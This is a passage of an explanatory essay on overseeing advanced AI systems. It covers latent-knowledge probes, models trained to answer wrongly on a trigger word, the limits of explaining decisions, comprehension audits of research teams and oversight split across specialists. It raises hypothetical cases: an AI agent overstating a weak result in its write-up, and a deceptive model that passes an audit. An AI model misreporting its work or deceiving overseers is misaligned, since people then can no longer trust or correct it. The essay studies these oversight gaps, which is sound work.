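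Other researchers have looked for signs of truth inside the network. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a pattern of activity that gives a statement and its opposite probabilities adding up to 1. Without using labels, they read answers from this pattern that were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own. But false beliefs can be consistent too. Someone who wrongly thinks the diamond is in the vault doesn't also think it is gone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that patterns unrelated to truth can pass the same consistency test. In their experiments, such methods sometimes picked up random words the researchers had added to the text.

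Mallen, Brumley and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could often still find the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifier. So the right answer can be recoverable from a model's internal activity even when its output is false. However, the cue for wrong answers was obvious, and the researchers had correct labels for the easier questions.

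Christiano and colleagues set a very high standard, because they reject any proposal that fails in a single plausible case. Real systems may be easier to deal with. A model that learned from human writing probably uses many human concepts, so a direct translator may be easy to find. This seems plausible for a question about a diamond, but less so for ideas that people have never had. When the owners cannot find out the truth by other means, they cannot directly tell which reporter they trained.

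### Are some decisions impossible to explain?

Even an honest reporter might have nothing useful to say if the true reasons are too complicated. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the researchers who proposed the chess-oracle experiment, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019) that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. A complete account of a neural network's decision would have to include everything that influenced it, down to the numbers that make up the network, which is more than any person could take in. A shorter account leaves something out, so it is not fully accurate.

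A rough count supports a version of this claim. Suppose a medical system uses 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient to recommend either surgery or drugs. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of these facts. A policy that gives a recommendation for each combination takes about a billion bits to write down if it follows no pattern. Ten pages of text hold about 20,000 characters, or at most 140,000 bits if each character takes seven. The great majority of possible policies therefore cannot be fully described in ten pages.

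Real medicine has patterns, and a useful policy may fit on one page. In some chess endgames with six pieces, however, the winning side needs more than 200 accurate moves, and players know of no principle that would produce them. Endgame databases contain the right move for every position in these endgames, but no explanation that a person could apply.

However, the argument is about explaining everything that led to a decision, and an overseer rarely needs that. She can check that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying its two factors, without knowing how they were found. The agents that proved Fermat's theorem produced about six billion units of text, and nobody has to follow all of it to accept the result. A partial explanation can also be enough for a particular decision. If a patient has a dangerous allergy to the only suitable drug, that fact alone may justify choosing surgery, however many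 other factors the system weighed.

Yampolskiy's claim is therefore probably true, but it matters most for the narrower set of decisions that depend on many small considerations at once, that no program can check, and whose outcomes come too late or never. A short explanation of such a decision may omit what made it right or wrong, and the overseer has no way to notice. Nobody knows how many important decisions are like this.

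### More work than people can read

Overseers may stop following the work long before it exceeds their ability, because there is so much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The figures cover slightly different groups, but they suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and the pattern may differ in the leading companies' private code.

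People who can't read everything tend to read summaries, and AI systems increasingly write those too. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Suppose an AI agent finds a training method that barely helps but describes it in its write-up as a major advance. People who already have a much better method can compare the two and see the exaggeration. A research manager who wants something new has no such comparison, and must either rerun the experiments or believe the write-up.

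#### Testing whether people understand

*Comprehension Audits* proposes testing the people responsible for the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, study it, and question the team at short notice in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team must explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made their choices. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone can explain each important part.

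The auditor then gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release systems. The auditors look for understanding that the team had when it approved the work, so studying hard the night before the audit should not help much.

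If a share *f* of all projects would fail and an auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, that chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous project. Seventeen random audits have a 1.7% chance of picking a single such project among 1,000. The proposal also lets auditors follow warning signs, which could improve the odds.

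No AI company has tried these audits. Auditors would need to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad answer, so they would face the same problem as the overseer. Under the standard, teams also don't have to explain a model's inner workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can reliably do so. A team could therefore pass by clearly explaining how it trained a model, even if that model is deceiving the team.

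The audits would still discourage people from approving work they have not tried to understand. The audits could also test other protocols. If a debate or a translator helps people understand a piece of work, those people should be able to explain it afterwards without help.

### Specialists who can each check one part

A problem may be too broad for any one person but still within reach of a group. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider a diagnosis that could fall into any of several medical fields. A cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but sure it is not heart disease. Yin and colleagues use such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct answers.

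Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in her field. If she says yes, they have the correct answer. If she says no, they have ruled out one wrong answer.

They then check how often the system avoids the answers that specialists have ruled out. A right answer always does. A wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 that a specialist might have ruled out, so it gets caught with probability 1/(K − 1). If the system avoids the excluded answer in a share *q* of cases, its estimated accuracy is

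accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, so the raw 90% is 20 percentage points too high.

Each exclusion carries less information than a known correct answer. For a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, about 3.9 exclusions give as precise an estimate of accuracy as one known answer. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71.

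In a test on medical abstracts, the estimate from exclusions alone was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from known answers. On a small set of company reports from 16 industries, the estimates were much further apart, at 10.8% and 19.4%. Yin and colleagues also used the exclusions to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found did better than standard designs. But no specialists took part in any of these tests, and the researchers generated the exclusions from answers they already had.

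Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. Suppose there are four options, and specialists wrongly rule out their own field in 5% of the cases that belong to it but make no other errors. A system that is right 90% of the time would then appear right about 86% of the time.

The method also assumes that the right answer lies in exactly one field. If every specialist were reliable, asking all of them would reveal the answer, so the group as a whole can already solve these problems. The cases that most need oversight may be harder to divide. A patient's symptoms might come from a heart drug that affects her kidneys, and the cardiologist and the kidney specialist might each truthfully report seeing no disease in the organ they treat. The same problem arises in software when two components each work as designed but fail together. An opposing system could point out such an interaction,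 but the specialists would have to understand enough of each other's fields to judge whether it is real.
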